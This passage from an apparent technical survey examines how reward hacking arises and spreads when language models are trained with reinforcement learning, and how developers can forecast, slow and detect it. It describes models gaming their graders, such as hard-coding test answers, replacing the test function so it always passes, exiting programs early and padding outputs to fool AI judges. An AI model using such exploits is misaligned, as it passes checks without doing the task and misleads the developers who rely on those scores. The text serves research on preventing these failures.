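The proof assumes a linear softmax policy, a target it can represent, and labels that follow the true preferences exactly. The last assumption matters most for exploits. If a flawed judge supplies the labels, and its preferences also fit the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, the same argument gives equally fast convergence to the policy that the judge favours. Better coverage therefore helps training find any behaviour the labels reward, including exploits.

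### Which exploits each source of data can reach

Fixed data can contain exploits too. In the coding example, suppose the developer samples eight responses for each of 960 problems that the model can't solve, and labels them with the flawed test suite. The 7,680 responses will contain about 77 uses of exploit A (hard-coding answers), of which 23 pass, and about 8 uses of exploit B (replacing the test function), of which 7 pass. Exploit C almost certainly won't appear. Because honest attempts fail on these problems, all of the roughly 30 passing responses are exploits. Offline training on pairs of passing and failing responses would teach the model A and B without another call to the grader.

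But the developer can read 30 responses before training, or run a stricter grader on them once. The online run of 76,800 rollouts keeps producing new winning responses, and produces more of them as an exploit spreads. Ten iterated rounds of 7,680 responses use the same number of rollouts, but the developer can inspect the responses during the nine pauses between rounds. If the first round made B ten times as common, the second batch would contain about 77 uses of B, and the developer could repair the tests and relabel the batch before training on it.

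If training on B makes C more common through shared parameters, an offline run has no samples of C to score, so it doesn't reinforce C directly, and the increase goes unnoticed until someone samples from the trained model. An online run begins to sample C, and the test suite rewards it every time. The online run is therefore more likely to make the model produce C regularly, but it is also more likely to leave examples of C in the logs while there is still time to stop training.

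The choice therefore depends on which scores the developer trusts. If the labels on a fixed set are reliable but the grader is untested on new responses, offline training with a sampled KL penalty limits the damage from grader errors. If the grader is hard to exploit, online training is better, and it also corrects drift that offline training can't detect. Iterated training suits cases where the developer expects the grader to need repairs.

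| Source of responses | Grader errors the run can find | How failure shows | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline: fixed pairs | Errors in the labels of the collected responses, and related responses that become likelier through shared parameters | Fresh samples from the trained model contain nonsense, padding or compliance with unsafe requests, while the loss still looks good | Low cost, and the developer can check all labels before training |
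| Iterated: new pairs each round | Errors on anything the model writes when a new batch is drawn; drift within a round goes unscored | An exploit takes a growing share of the winning responses from one batch to the next | Regular points for inspecting winners, repairing the grader and relabelling |
| Fully online: fresh responses each step | Errors on anything the model comes to write during the run, including exploits that were too rare to appear at the start | Proxy reward rises while a stricter grader's score stalls or falls | Corrects drift quickly when the grader is right, and had the best results in the 2024 comparisons |

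## Setting the learning rate, batch size, rollouts and training length

In online training, the developer sets the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. The developer also sets the batch size and the rollouts per prompt, which control how many responses go into each update, and the training length, which is the number of updates. All of these settings can affect when an exploit takes over, and some can also affect whether it takes over at all.

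### Steps, rollouts and distance

People often speak of "more optimisation" without saying what there is more of. It could be optimiser steps, total rollouts, or KL divergence from the starting model. For the coding example, on problems the model can't solve, these measures give very different pictures:

| Exploit | Average rollouts until its first reward | The same in steps of 256 rollouts | KL divergence when it fills half of all responses |
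|---|---|---|---|
| A, hard-codes the answers | 330 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| B, replaces the test function | 1,100 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| C, ends the program early | 1,000,000 | 3,900 | 6.2 |

Exploit C needs 900 times as many rollouts as B to earn its first reward, but a policy that uses C half of the time is only about twice as far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, as one that uses B half of the time. A cap on KL divergence therefore does little to separate a rare exploit from a common one. The rollout count determines when rewarded examples become available, but how strongly the model learns from them depends on the learning rate. In the growth equation, 300 steps at one small learning rate have the same effect as 150 steps at twice that rate.

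### The LeetCode loophole

Much of the controlled evidence comes from the loophole described earlier, in which Wong and colleagues let Qwen3-4B redefine the function that runs the tests. The tasks are LeetCode problems, and each prompt names run_tests() as the function that will evaluate the solution but doesn't include its code. A response gets 3 points for passing and 0.5 for code that compiles, so a successful exploit earns as much as a correct solution. The researchers used 992 problems, with 16 rollouts for each of 16 problems per step, so one pass through the problems takes 62 steps. They ran each setting ten times for 400 steps, with random seeds that mainly changed the order of the problems. The model found many versions of the exploit. Some of its test functions returned immediately, some checked only the examples in the problem, and some printed results without comparing them to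 anything.

In an earlier version of this environment, the untrained model used or attempted the exploit in about 0.09% of responses, close to the rate made up for exploit B, and hacking took over after 80 to 100 steps. That rate gives an exposure of at most 0.23. For that exposure, the timing formula from the experiments with AI judges predicts that hacking starts around step 1,200, more than ten times too late. The formula doesn't include the learning rate. The LeetCode runs, like many of the keyword runs described earlier, trained a small set of added weights at a high learning rate, which may explain much of the difference.

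### Simulating runs before training

Of the 325 runs by Deng and colleagues, 305 used this loophole. The other 20 used prompts that asked for minimal code and showed example tests, which encourages hard-coding. The 33 recipes varied the order of the problems, the rollouts, the learning rate, the model (Qwen3 with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters) and the KL penalty. Together, the runs generated more than 19 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

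They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. For the test-function loophole, their count of hacks includes failed attempts and correct solutions that come with a rigged test function. Wong and colleagues instead use the point where exploits outnumber correct responses. Since their model solved about 35% of problems when hacking began, their threshold would usually come earlier in the same run than the 50% threshold.

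SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues built, tracks behaviours instead of weights. For each prompt it stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, hacks or does something else. The starting values for the test-function loophole come from 1,024 responses per prompt. At each simulated step, the program draws rollouts for the prompts that the recipe schedules, and then updates all prompts by a rule of the form

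S_{t+1} ∝ a(B_t) · S_t + b(B_t),

where S_t holds the probabilities at step t and B_t the outcomes just drawn. The factor a strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The term b adds new ones, so a hack on one problem can raise the rate of hacking on another. Both depend on the sampled outcomes, weighted by advantages like those in GRPO. The working version applies the rule to changes in the logits, smooths them over successive steps and scales them by the learning rate. The researchers fit a and b to recorded runs, then simulate a new recipe 100 times to get a distribution of onset steps.

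After being fitted to ten runs of the small model, SimHack predicted onset in the larger model for eight recipes. Compared with ten real runs of each recipe, its predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five of the ten real runs to predict the median of the other five gave an error of 23.5%. SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. The two methods were almost equally good at predicting the 20th percentile of onset, the early end of the distribution, which matters more to a cautious developer.

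Part of SimHack's advantage is statistical, because a median of 100 simulated runs is much less noisy than a median of five runs. One of the eight recipes was also trivial to predict, as explained below. Without it, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The method still needs little compute, since the ten reference runs take about 133 GPU-hours and a single run of the larger model takes 49. But it requires a detector to label the hacks and reference runs in which hacking occurs, on the same pool of prompts, so it can predict when a known exploit will take over but can't find an unknown one.

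The 23.5% measures how much runs of a single recipe differ. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, it implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 40% of the typical onset. A developer would then need about 60 runs of each recipe to reliably detect a 20% change in onset, and about six to detect a doubling, so one run per setting shows almost nothing about that setting's effect.

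### Learning rate

The recipe that was trivial to predict used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the usual 7 × 10⁻⁵. Both methods had exactly zero error on it. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset of any run that never reaches the threshold, so the zero errors almost certainly mean that none of the ten runs reached it. The other recipes, which used the usual rate, did reach onset.

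The runs at the lower rate may have stopped too soon to hack, so they don't show that a lower rate prevents hacking. The learning rate warmed up for ten steps and then declined along a cosine curve. If it falls to zero by the end of a 200-step run, which is close to the average length for the larger model, the lower rate provides about as much learning over the whole run as the usual rate provides by step 45. Stopping too soon would also have cut short the runs' honest learning. With such a schedule, the planned length also affects the learning rate throughout the run. By step 100, a run planned for 400 steps has accumulated about 16% more learning than a run planned for 200.

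When the learning rate is small, changing it should mostly just speed up or slow down training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) checked this in a toy problem by comparing training in discrete steps with the continuous growth curve. The differences in probabilities grew with the learning rate but were only around 0.01 at a rate of 0.4.

With other optimisers and larger steps, the learning rate can change where training ends up. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) ran the clearest test in *Wrong the Same Way*, training a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. With only 100 possible answers, they could compute every probability exactly. The grader accepted the correct answer and one planted wrong answer per problem. The planted answer was the same for every problem in one condition and specific to each problem in another. In the starting model, it made up about 13% of accepted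 responses, averaged over problems.

With the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001, the shared wrong answer rose to 16% on average after 400 steps, with individual runs ending between 2% and 56%. At 0.003 it rose to about 73%, and it increased in all ten runs. Reward from the grader was nearly the same at both rates, so a developer watching only that reward would have no reason to prefer the lower one.

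A wrong answer that worked on only one problem became rarer at the three lowest learning rates in all ten runs, and more common at the two highest, where accuracy collapsed. It became rarer because each problem on which an answer fails makes that answer less likely on the others, through the shared parameters. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the effect of sharing an answer across problems disappeared. An exploit like B or C, which works on nearly every problem, is hardly suppressed in this way. The planted answers came from supervised training and the model is very small, so the experiment is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any particular learning rate.

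### Rollouts per prompt and batch size

More rollouts give the model more chances to sample an exploit. At exploit B's starting rate, a batch has a 21% chance of containing a rewarded example with 256 rollouts per step and a 60% chance with 1,024. Deng and colleagues found that exploitation started earlier when they raised the rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64. But they kept 16 prompts per step, so the batch also grew, from 256 rollouts to 512 or 1,024, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rollouts per prompt from that of batch size.

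Under the growth law for GRPO, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt should about halve the number of steps before a rare exploit's onset but double the total number of rollouts. Whether the change appears to speed up or delay the exploit therefore depends on whether the developer counts steps or rollouts.

Under this law, adding prompts with the same number of rollouts for each doesn't change the average growth per step, because the update averages over prompts. It mainly reduces the noise, which should make repeated runs more similar. With Adam, a larger batch may also let an exploit take over in fewer steps, because Adam divides each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. In a small batch most of that size can be noise, so reducing the noise lets a consistent signal move the parameters further.

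With a fixed batch of 256 rollouts, using 32 prompts with 8 rollouts each instead of 4 prompts with 64 each would slow the growth of a rare exploit and an equally rare correct solution by the same factor of three. Reducing the number of rollouts per prompt is therefore a poor defence on problems where correct solutions are about as rare as exploits. It makes more sense where the model already succeeds fairly often.

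### Prompt order and the number of prompts

An easier set of problems delays hacking, as described earlier, but an easy-to-hard order seems to bring it forward. In Deng and colleagues' runs, hacking began earlier when training started with the problems the model solved most often than it did with many other orders. They suggest this happens because the hard problems are left for later, when few correct responses remain to compete with an exploit. Teachers and machine learning researchers have long favoured easy-first orders, so developers may well choose one without considering reward hacking.

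The researchers used SimHack to screen problem orders before training. They picked four hand-designed orders for which it predicted late onset, and compared them in real runs with four standard ones: random, easy problems first, hack-prone problems first and hack-prone problems last. Onset came 96.6% later on average with the selected orders. The share of correct, honest responses before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the delay didn't come from slower learning. Across all eight orders, predicted and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is the best result for any setting relative to the compute it needs, since changing the order uses no extra rollouts. However, it comes from one pool of 992 problems, and is little evidence of which orders would work well for other problems.

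SimHack can also rank prompts by how much rewarding a hack on them increases hacking on other prompts. The top-ranked prompt in the hard-coding runs was to count the ways to colour a grid, and the example solution stored three answers and returned 0 for everything else. At the start, code that merely happened to pass the visible examples was more common than clear-cut hard-coding, but hard-coding became dominant. A developer who inspects only the most frequent failures could miss the prompts that spread the exploit.

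The number of distinct prompts also matters. With fewer prompts, a run of the same length visits each one more often. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training on a random 20% of the prompts, with all other settings unchanged, sped up the training dynamics, including reward hacking. The smaller set harmed generalisation much more when the reward came from correct answers than when it came from an AI judge. Learning to convince the judge apparently carries over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them, so a small dataset weakens the model's problem solving more than its ability to convince the judge.

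### How far to train

Before researchers recorded when individual exploits began, they described overtraining by plotting true reward against KL divergence. The best-known curves come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

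With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. True reward rises, peaks and falls, and larger proxies have a smaller β and so a later peak. The researchers chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

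In the second formula, the gain peaks at ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at ln d = α/β, so d is e (about 2.7) times as large when the gain is gone as at the peak. Gao and colleagues also found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps without a KL penalty, which makes d roughly proportional to steps. A run whose true reward peaked at step 100 would therefore have lost its entire gain by about step 270. That leaves some room for error in choosing a stopping point, but only if someone measures true reward.

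Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. A policy can move far in directions unrelated to reward, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour.

Later work has extended the curves. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of preference data. Its law makes performance roughly proportional to

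√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more true reward. Since the limit is logarithmic, a developer would have to square the number of comparisons to make twice the distance useful.

These curves describe learned reward models, which have many small errors that training exploits gradually. With a test suite that the policy can bypass outright, an exploit can instead stay rare for a long time and then suddenly take over. True reward can then fall within a few steps, and a smooth curve fitted to the earlier part of the run would not predict the drop.

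### A rule for stopping in time

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. As in the proof of the hackability theorem, each policy is a point given by its visit counts, and each reward rises fastest in one direction. With finitely many states and actions, the possible points form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never act at random. Inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90° apart. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, which may lower the true reward.

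Suppose a policy divides limited effort between passing visible tests, x, and handling unusual inputs, y, with x + y at most 1. The proxy is 2x + y and the true reward is x + 2y, so their gradients are 37° apart. If the policy starts from zero effort and follows the proxy's gradient, it reaches the effort limit at x = 2/3 and y = 1/3, and the true reward rises from 0 to 1.33. After that, the policy can raise the proxy further only by moving effort from y to x. By the time it reaches x = 1 and y = 0, the proxy has risen from 1.67 to 2 and the true reward has fallen to 1.

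Their stopping rule needs an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the angle between the path and the proxy's direction, added to this bound, exceeds 90°, because some true reward within the bound would then fall. In the example, the path turns 72° from the proxy's direction when it slides along the limit. With a bound of 37°, the sum is 109°, so training stops at the limit, where the true reward is highest. The researchers prove that this kind of rule finds the last point at which the true reward is certain not to have fallen.

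Being certain to avoid a decline can mean giving up a lot of true reward. If the true reward were 3x + 2y, which is only 7° from the proxy, the same bound would stop training at a true reward of 2.67, although continuing would have raised it to 3. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule only where avoiding a decline matters much more than performance. They also note that the visit counts and the angle take a lot of computation. For a language model, computing them exactly is infeasible because there are so many possible texts.

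A commenter on the researchers' own summary objected that real proxies usually fail because they stop resembling the goal in unfamiliar situations, rather than because they are slightly wrong everywhere. One of the researchers agreed that their angle weights all states and actions equally, so two rewards can look close on the behaviour people usually see and still be far apart by this measure. The coding example has the same problem, because the test suite's 0.96 correlation with correctness was measured on responses that almost never end a program early, so it puts no useful bound on the angle. Policy-gradient training also doesn't follow the steepest path in visit counts, since it favours responses that are already common. The geometry explains why stopping early can help, but a developer can't use it to calculate when to stop.

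### KL penalties and clipping

For the coding example, the formula from the derivation of DPO gives the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. If the rewards for A and B equal their acceptance rates, 0.3 and 0.9, then on a problem the model can't solve, the best policy uses C 96% of the time at β = 0.01 and B 87% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.2, the three exploits make up only 12% of responses. But if the model already solves a problem honestly 5% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.2 is honest 87% of the time. In principle, a strong penalty can block rare exploits while still letting more common honest solutions spread.

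Developers usually set β far lower. Deng and colleagues used 0.001 by default, and many recent recipes omit the penalty. GRPO rescales rewards, so the values above don't carry over exactly, but 0.001 is about a hundredth of what the example would require.

The same formula shows that the penalty doesn't change the odds between two responses with equal rewards, as Li and colleagues point out, so the best penalised policy keeps the starting model's mix of honest and dishonest successes on each problem. In their multiplication experiment, training with a coefficient of 0.3 therefore no longer suppressed wrong answers that worked on only one problem, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

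Experiments with AI judges and reward models have given different results on how much a KL penalty helps. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. Training ended at a lower KL divergence, but with the same true reward as an unpenalised run at that divergence. They warned that this could depend on their other settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 when training Llama-3.1-8B against an AI judge. All the models hacked to a similar degree, as measured by a stronger judge's scores.

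A much larger benefit appears in Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward for correctness came either from a fixed rule or from an AI judge with 1.5 billion parameters that could see the right answer. The table gives the share of test problems that the models really solved:

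| Training | 0.5B, rule | 0.5B, AI judge | 1.5B, rule | 1.5B, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger model learned to fool the judge so thoroughly that it solved almost nothing. A KL penalty of 0.05 prevented most of this. With the rule-based reward, however, the penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by eight percentage points. The results for the larger model may each come from a single run, so the size of the penalty's benefit is uncertain. How much the exploit differs from ordinary responses may explain the conflict with the other studies. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, one model fooled the judge with excessive brackets and invented tags. A starting model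 rarely writes these, so a KL penalty strongly discourages them. The penalty does less to discourage an exploit that looks like normal writing, because such an exploit adds little KL divergence.

Clipping also limits each batch's effect. PPO and GRPO stop reinforcing a token once its probability has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%, since the model sampled the batch. If a recipe makes only one update per batch, the probabilities haven't changed when it computes the gradient, so the clip never applies. With several updates per batch, clipping limits the growth in a rare token's probability to about a fifth per batch. An exploit that depends on one such token would then need at least 34 batches to go from a probability of 1 in 1,000 to one half, and 72 from 1 in a million. By this calculation, clipping could stop a single lucky batch from committing the model to an exploit,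 but it couldn't prevent the model from learning the exploit over a 300-step run. Gao and colleagues observed, without knowing why, that PPO's built-in restraint, which compares the policy with a recent version of itself, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty for leaving the starting model.

### Flat and sharp optima

Gradient regularisation, the last row of the table, doesn't limit distance. Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that an exploit is often a sharp peak in the proxy reward, where a small change to the response would lose most of the score. A legitimate solution should lie in a flatter region, since many variations of it are also good. They therefore subtract a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the reward, which steers training toward flat regions. The program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes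 the gradient again, and uses the difference between the two. The second computation increased update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one set-up, where generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

Their proof connects flatness to accurate reward, but only for continuous actions with normally distributed noise and a true reward that changes smoothly. Text doesn't fit these assumptions well, so the evidence for language models is mainly experimental. Besides the results in the table, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a learned reward model beat reference responses 59.2% of the time with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. In a related set-up, the researchers tuned the learning rate for each method and gradient regularisation worked best at the highest rate they tried, so its advantage doesn't come from simply training more slowly.

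Another of their experiments shows that two training procedures with the same optimal policy can reach policies of different quality. They used a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference point to the current policy. In theory, if each stage reaches its own optimum, k stages with a penalty of β lead to the same policy as a single run with a penalty of β/k. On a summarisation task, proxy reward was similar where the two should match in theory, but true reward was clearly higher with the resets. No single KL penalty they tried achieved as much true reward at the same KL divergence. Distance from the starting model therefore doesn't determine true reward, although it had seemed to in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

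A policy in a flat region of the reward can still be exploiting it. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could make matters worse if the proxy is wrong over broad regions, although they didn't encounter any. Exploit B may be such a region. There are many ways to write a test function that always passes, and the suite rewards nearly all of them, so small changes to the code hardly affect the reward. The experiments covered reward models, formatting rewards and AI judges, but no test suite that a program could bypass.

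### What each setting is likely to do

The last column matters as much as the second, because a setting that delays exploits and honest learning equally only makes the run longer.

| Change | Expected effect on onset | Strength of evidence | Cost to honest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Later in steps; can also keep an exploit from taking over | Moderate: ten coding runs at one lower rate (Deng and colleagues) and an exact toy model (Li and colleagues) | Slows it about equally, but very high rates can destroy accuracy |
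| Fewer rollouts per prompt | Later in steps | Moderate: Deng and colleagues changed group size and batch size together | Slows learning on problems the model rarely solves |
| More prompts per step | Less variation between runs; possibly earlier with Adam | Weak: calculation only | None expected per step, but each step costs more |
| Shorter run | Leaves out exploits that need more time | Strong for reward models (Gao and colleagues); depends on the exploit elsewhere | Loses any honest gains still to come |
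| Order chosen by simulation instead of easy problems first | About twice as late as with standard orders | Moderate: eight orders, one pool of problems | None found |
| More distinct prompts | Later | Weak: one comparison of dataset sizes | Slower gains on the training set, better generalisation |
| Stronger KL penalty | Ranges from no clear effect to preventing most hacking | Mixed: studies of AI judges disagree | From almost none to 16 percentage points of accuracy |
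| Clipping with several updates per batch | Caps growth per batch | Weak: calculation only | Also caps the growth of rare correct solutions |
| Gradient regularisation | Less hacking of reward models and AI judges | Moderate: several tasks, small models, one research team | None found in most tests; extra computation |

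## Watching a run for a growing exploit

Two runs of the same recipe can differ widely in when an exploit takes over, so the run itself still needs watching even after a good forecast made before training, such as one from Deng and colleagues' simulator. Proxy reward, which every training program records, is the easiest thing to watch, but it rises whether the model is learning the task or an exploit.

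### How exploits can spread behind a rising reward

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin divide a model's responses into three groups. Correct responses do the task, and the grader accepts them. Hacks fail the task, but the grader accepts them. The grader rejects everything else. The paper assumes that the grader never rejects a correct response and that the reward is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one.

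Let p be the share of all responses that the grader accepts, and q the share of hacks among the accepted ones. Correct responses make up p(1 − q) of the total, but average reward is p regardless of q. Suppose acceptance rises from 40% to 60% during a run while q rises from 10% to 45%. Reward rises by 20 percentage points, but correct responses fall from 36% to 33% of the total. If q had risen only to 30%, correct responses would have increased to 42%, and the reward curve would have been the same.

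For each group, there is a direction in parameter space that raises the log of the group's probability fastest. Call these directions s_G for correct responses, s_H for hacks and s_N for rejected responses. Under exact-gradient training, the hacked share q grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. For example, if most rejected programs crash, training teaches the model to write programs that run. If this helps hard-coded programs more than real solutions, leakage is positive. Leakage is negative if the habits that separate real solutions from failures also make hard-coding less likely.

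The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common.

When leakage is negative, there is a tipping point. This was tested in a small artificial problem with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, where every probability could be computed exactly. In the main setting, leakage started at −1 and |s_H − s_G|² at 4, which puts the initial tipping point at q = 25%. When hacks started as 10% of accepted responses, correctness rose throughout the run. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Changing only the features of the rejected responses moved the tipping point.

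If each group is a single response with its own logit, the tipping point is one half, so the more common accepted group grows relative to the other. Wong and colleagues define onset as the point where exploits outnumber correct responses, which in this simple case is the same as the tipping point.

### What rewards and samples can't reveal

Two training runs can have the same starting model, prompts, grader and random numbers even though every accepted response is correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second. Both models write the same first batch, the grader gives both batches the same rewards, and the training program makes the same update. The same holds at every later step, so the two runs leave identical records. A monitor that uses only the record raises an alarm in both runs or in neither, so its chance of detecting hacks in the second run equals its chance of a false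 alarm in the first.

Knowing that hacks exist isn't enough to identify them. Moya and colleagues take one labelling of the accepted responses and swap every "correct" with "wrong". Both labellings fit the record, and both contain hacks. For any accepted response, a monitor's verdict is wrong at least half the time under one of the two labellings. The same swap shows that no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct responses. This applies to the KL penalty and gradient regularisation, although either may work well on a particular task.

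The proof assumes that every labelling consistent with the grader is possible. Someone who reads a test function that always returns True knows it tests nothing, which rules out many labellings. The researchers acknowledge that knowledge of the task can defeat their argument. A monitor that reads code can therefore succeed, but only because it uses information about correctness that the rewards don't contain. An audit, which independently checks whether an accepted response is correct, supplies that information directly.

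Moya and colleagues tested audits on the language model Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the grader checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn reward by copying it. Fine-tuning had taught the model to copy the hint in some responses and to solve the task in others. Over 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses each, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, and correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

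They then used audits to correct each update. They estimated the direction that makes hacks more likely, removed the part of it that would change the acceptance rate, and moved the model the opposite way. Because this correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct responses. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response (about 293 per run) and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter (about 72). Skipping the removal step gave about the same final correctness, but correctness rose more slowly early on.

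So few audits were enough partly because hacks were common, making up 39% of the starting model's responses. If only 1 in 1,000 accepted responses had been a hack, 72 audits would have had a 93% chance of finding none.

### Whether the model can predict the grader

A model may learn what its grader accepts before it regularly exploits that grader. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming-contest problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite, which had the same three weaknesses as the suite in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment. A separate, complete suite measured true correctness.

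At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same problems and finished solutions, and asked three questions. Is the solution correct? Would a limited test suite accept it? Is there a way it could pass such a suite while failing the task? Two AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 5. The combined score is the share of known hacks for which all three answers scored at least 4.

| Training step | Event |
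|---|---|
| 27 | The model begins to assess correctness |
| 47 | It begins to predict what the tests will accept |
| About 100 | The pass rate on the complete tests peaks at 49% |
| 103 | It begins to explain how a wrong solution could pass |
| 124 | The combined score reaches 0.35 |
| 164 | Sustained hacking begins |

A response counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete suite and less than 10% on the complete one. Hacking counted as sustained if at least a quarter of responses were hacks at two checkpoints in a row. By the end of training, about 65% of responses were hacks, and the pass rate on the complete suite had fallen to 12%.

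Sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away when the combined score was about 0.15, about 40 steps away at 0.35, and about 20 steps away at 0.55. The score also provided information beyond the current hack rate. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of responses were hacks, the hack rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high.

The model's written reasoning was less informative, since it lacked about a third of the exploit explanations that the questions drew out. Measurements of the model's internal activations showed each of the three abilities a few steps earlier than the questions did. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) also finds that activations can often reveal hacking while the visible text still looks harmless, and recommends using them alongside checks of finished outputs.

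Across several models, higher scores generally went with more hacking, but the link was not exact. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with a score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, compared with 0.62 and 48% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score of the models compared, 0.82, but the same 48% hack rate as the larger Qwen model. A model can therefore score high on understanding an exploit without using it at every opportunity.

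The researchers chose the 0.35 threshold to describe runs they had already seen, and their questions used hacks they already knew about. The complete tests may have given a warning just as early, since their pass rate peaked before the score reached 0.35. The score is most useful when a developer can't check correctness often, because computing the score requires only a fixed set of questions for each checkpoint.

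### Estimating an exploit's rate while it is rare

Even a model that recognises an exploit may write it too rarely for ordinary sampling to measure. EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling, starting the model off with reasoning that leads toward an exploit and letting it finish. Because the model would rarely begin that way on its own, the researchers weighted each resulting exploit by the opening's probability under the studied model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of attempts.

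Suppose a second model writes a certain opening in 1 of 10 attempts, and the studied model writes it in 1 of 100,000. Each exploit that follows this opening gets a weight of 0.0001. If half the continuations are exploits, the opening adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.0001, or 5 in a million, to the estimate. This is correct because the studied model writes the opening once in 100,000 responses and then exploits half the time.

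For the second model, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS 20B on exploits without any reasoning, then had it write reasoning before its solutions. The first 100 words of this reasoning led the first checkpoint of the studied model to produce exploits 18.6% of the time, compared with less than 1% for openings written by Claude. To check the estimates, EleutherAI also measured the rates directly, with up to 64 attempts per problem.

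| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

The estimates were at first two to five orders of magnitude too low, and came close to the measured rates only once exploits were common enough to find by ordinary sampling. The measured rate at the first checkpoint is uncertain because it comes from two exploits in about 10,000 attempts.

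The method is correct on average over unlimited samples, but in practice it fails if the openings miss the usual routes to an exploit. All the openings came from a model trained to cheat, while most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning and looked accidental. By checkpoint 44 most exploits looked deliberate, but the first exploit-related word typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning.

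Beigi and colleagues saw a similar change during reinforcement learning. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the reasoning acknowledged that the output was wrong. A monitor that searches the reasoning for words like "cheat" would therefore miss many of the early exploits that an early warning depends on.

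The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the slope over the first two or three checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would later exceed 10% of responses. With three checkpoints, the slope perfectly separated the six types that did from the ten cases that didn't. With two, it scored 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5. The probability of example exploits written directly after the prompt predicted no better than guessing.

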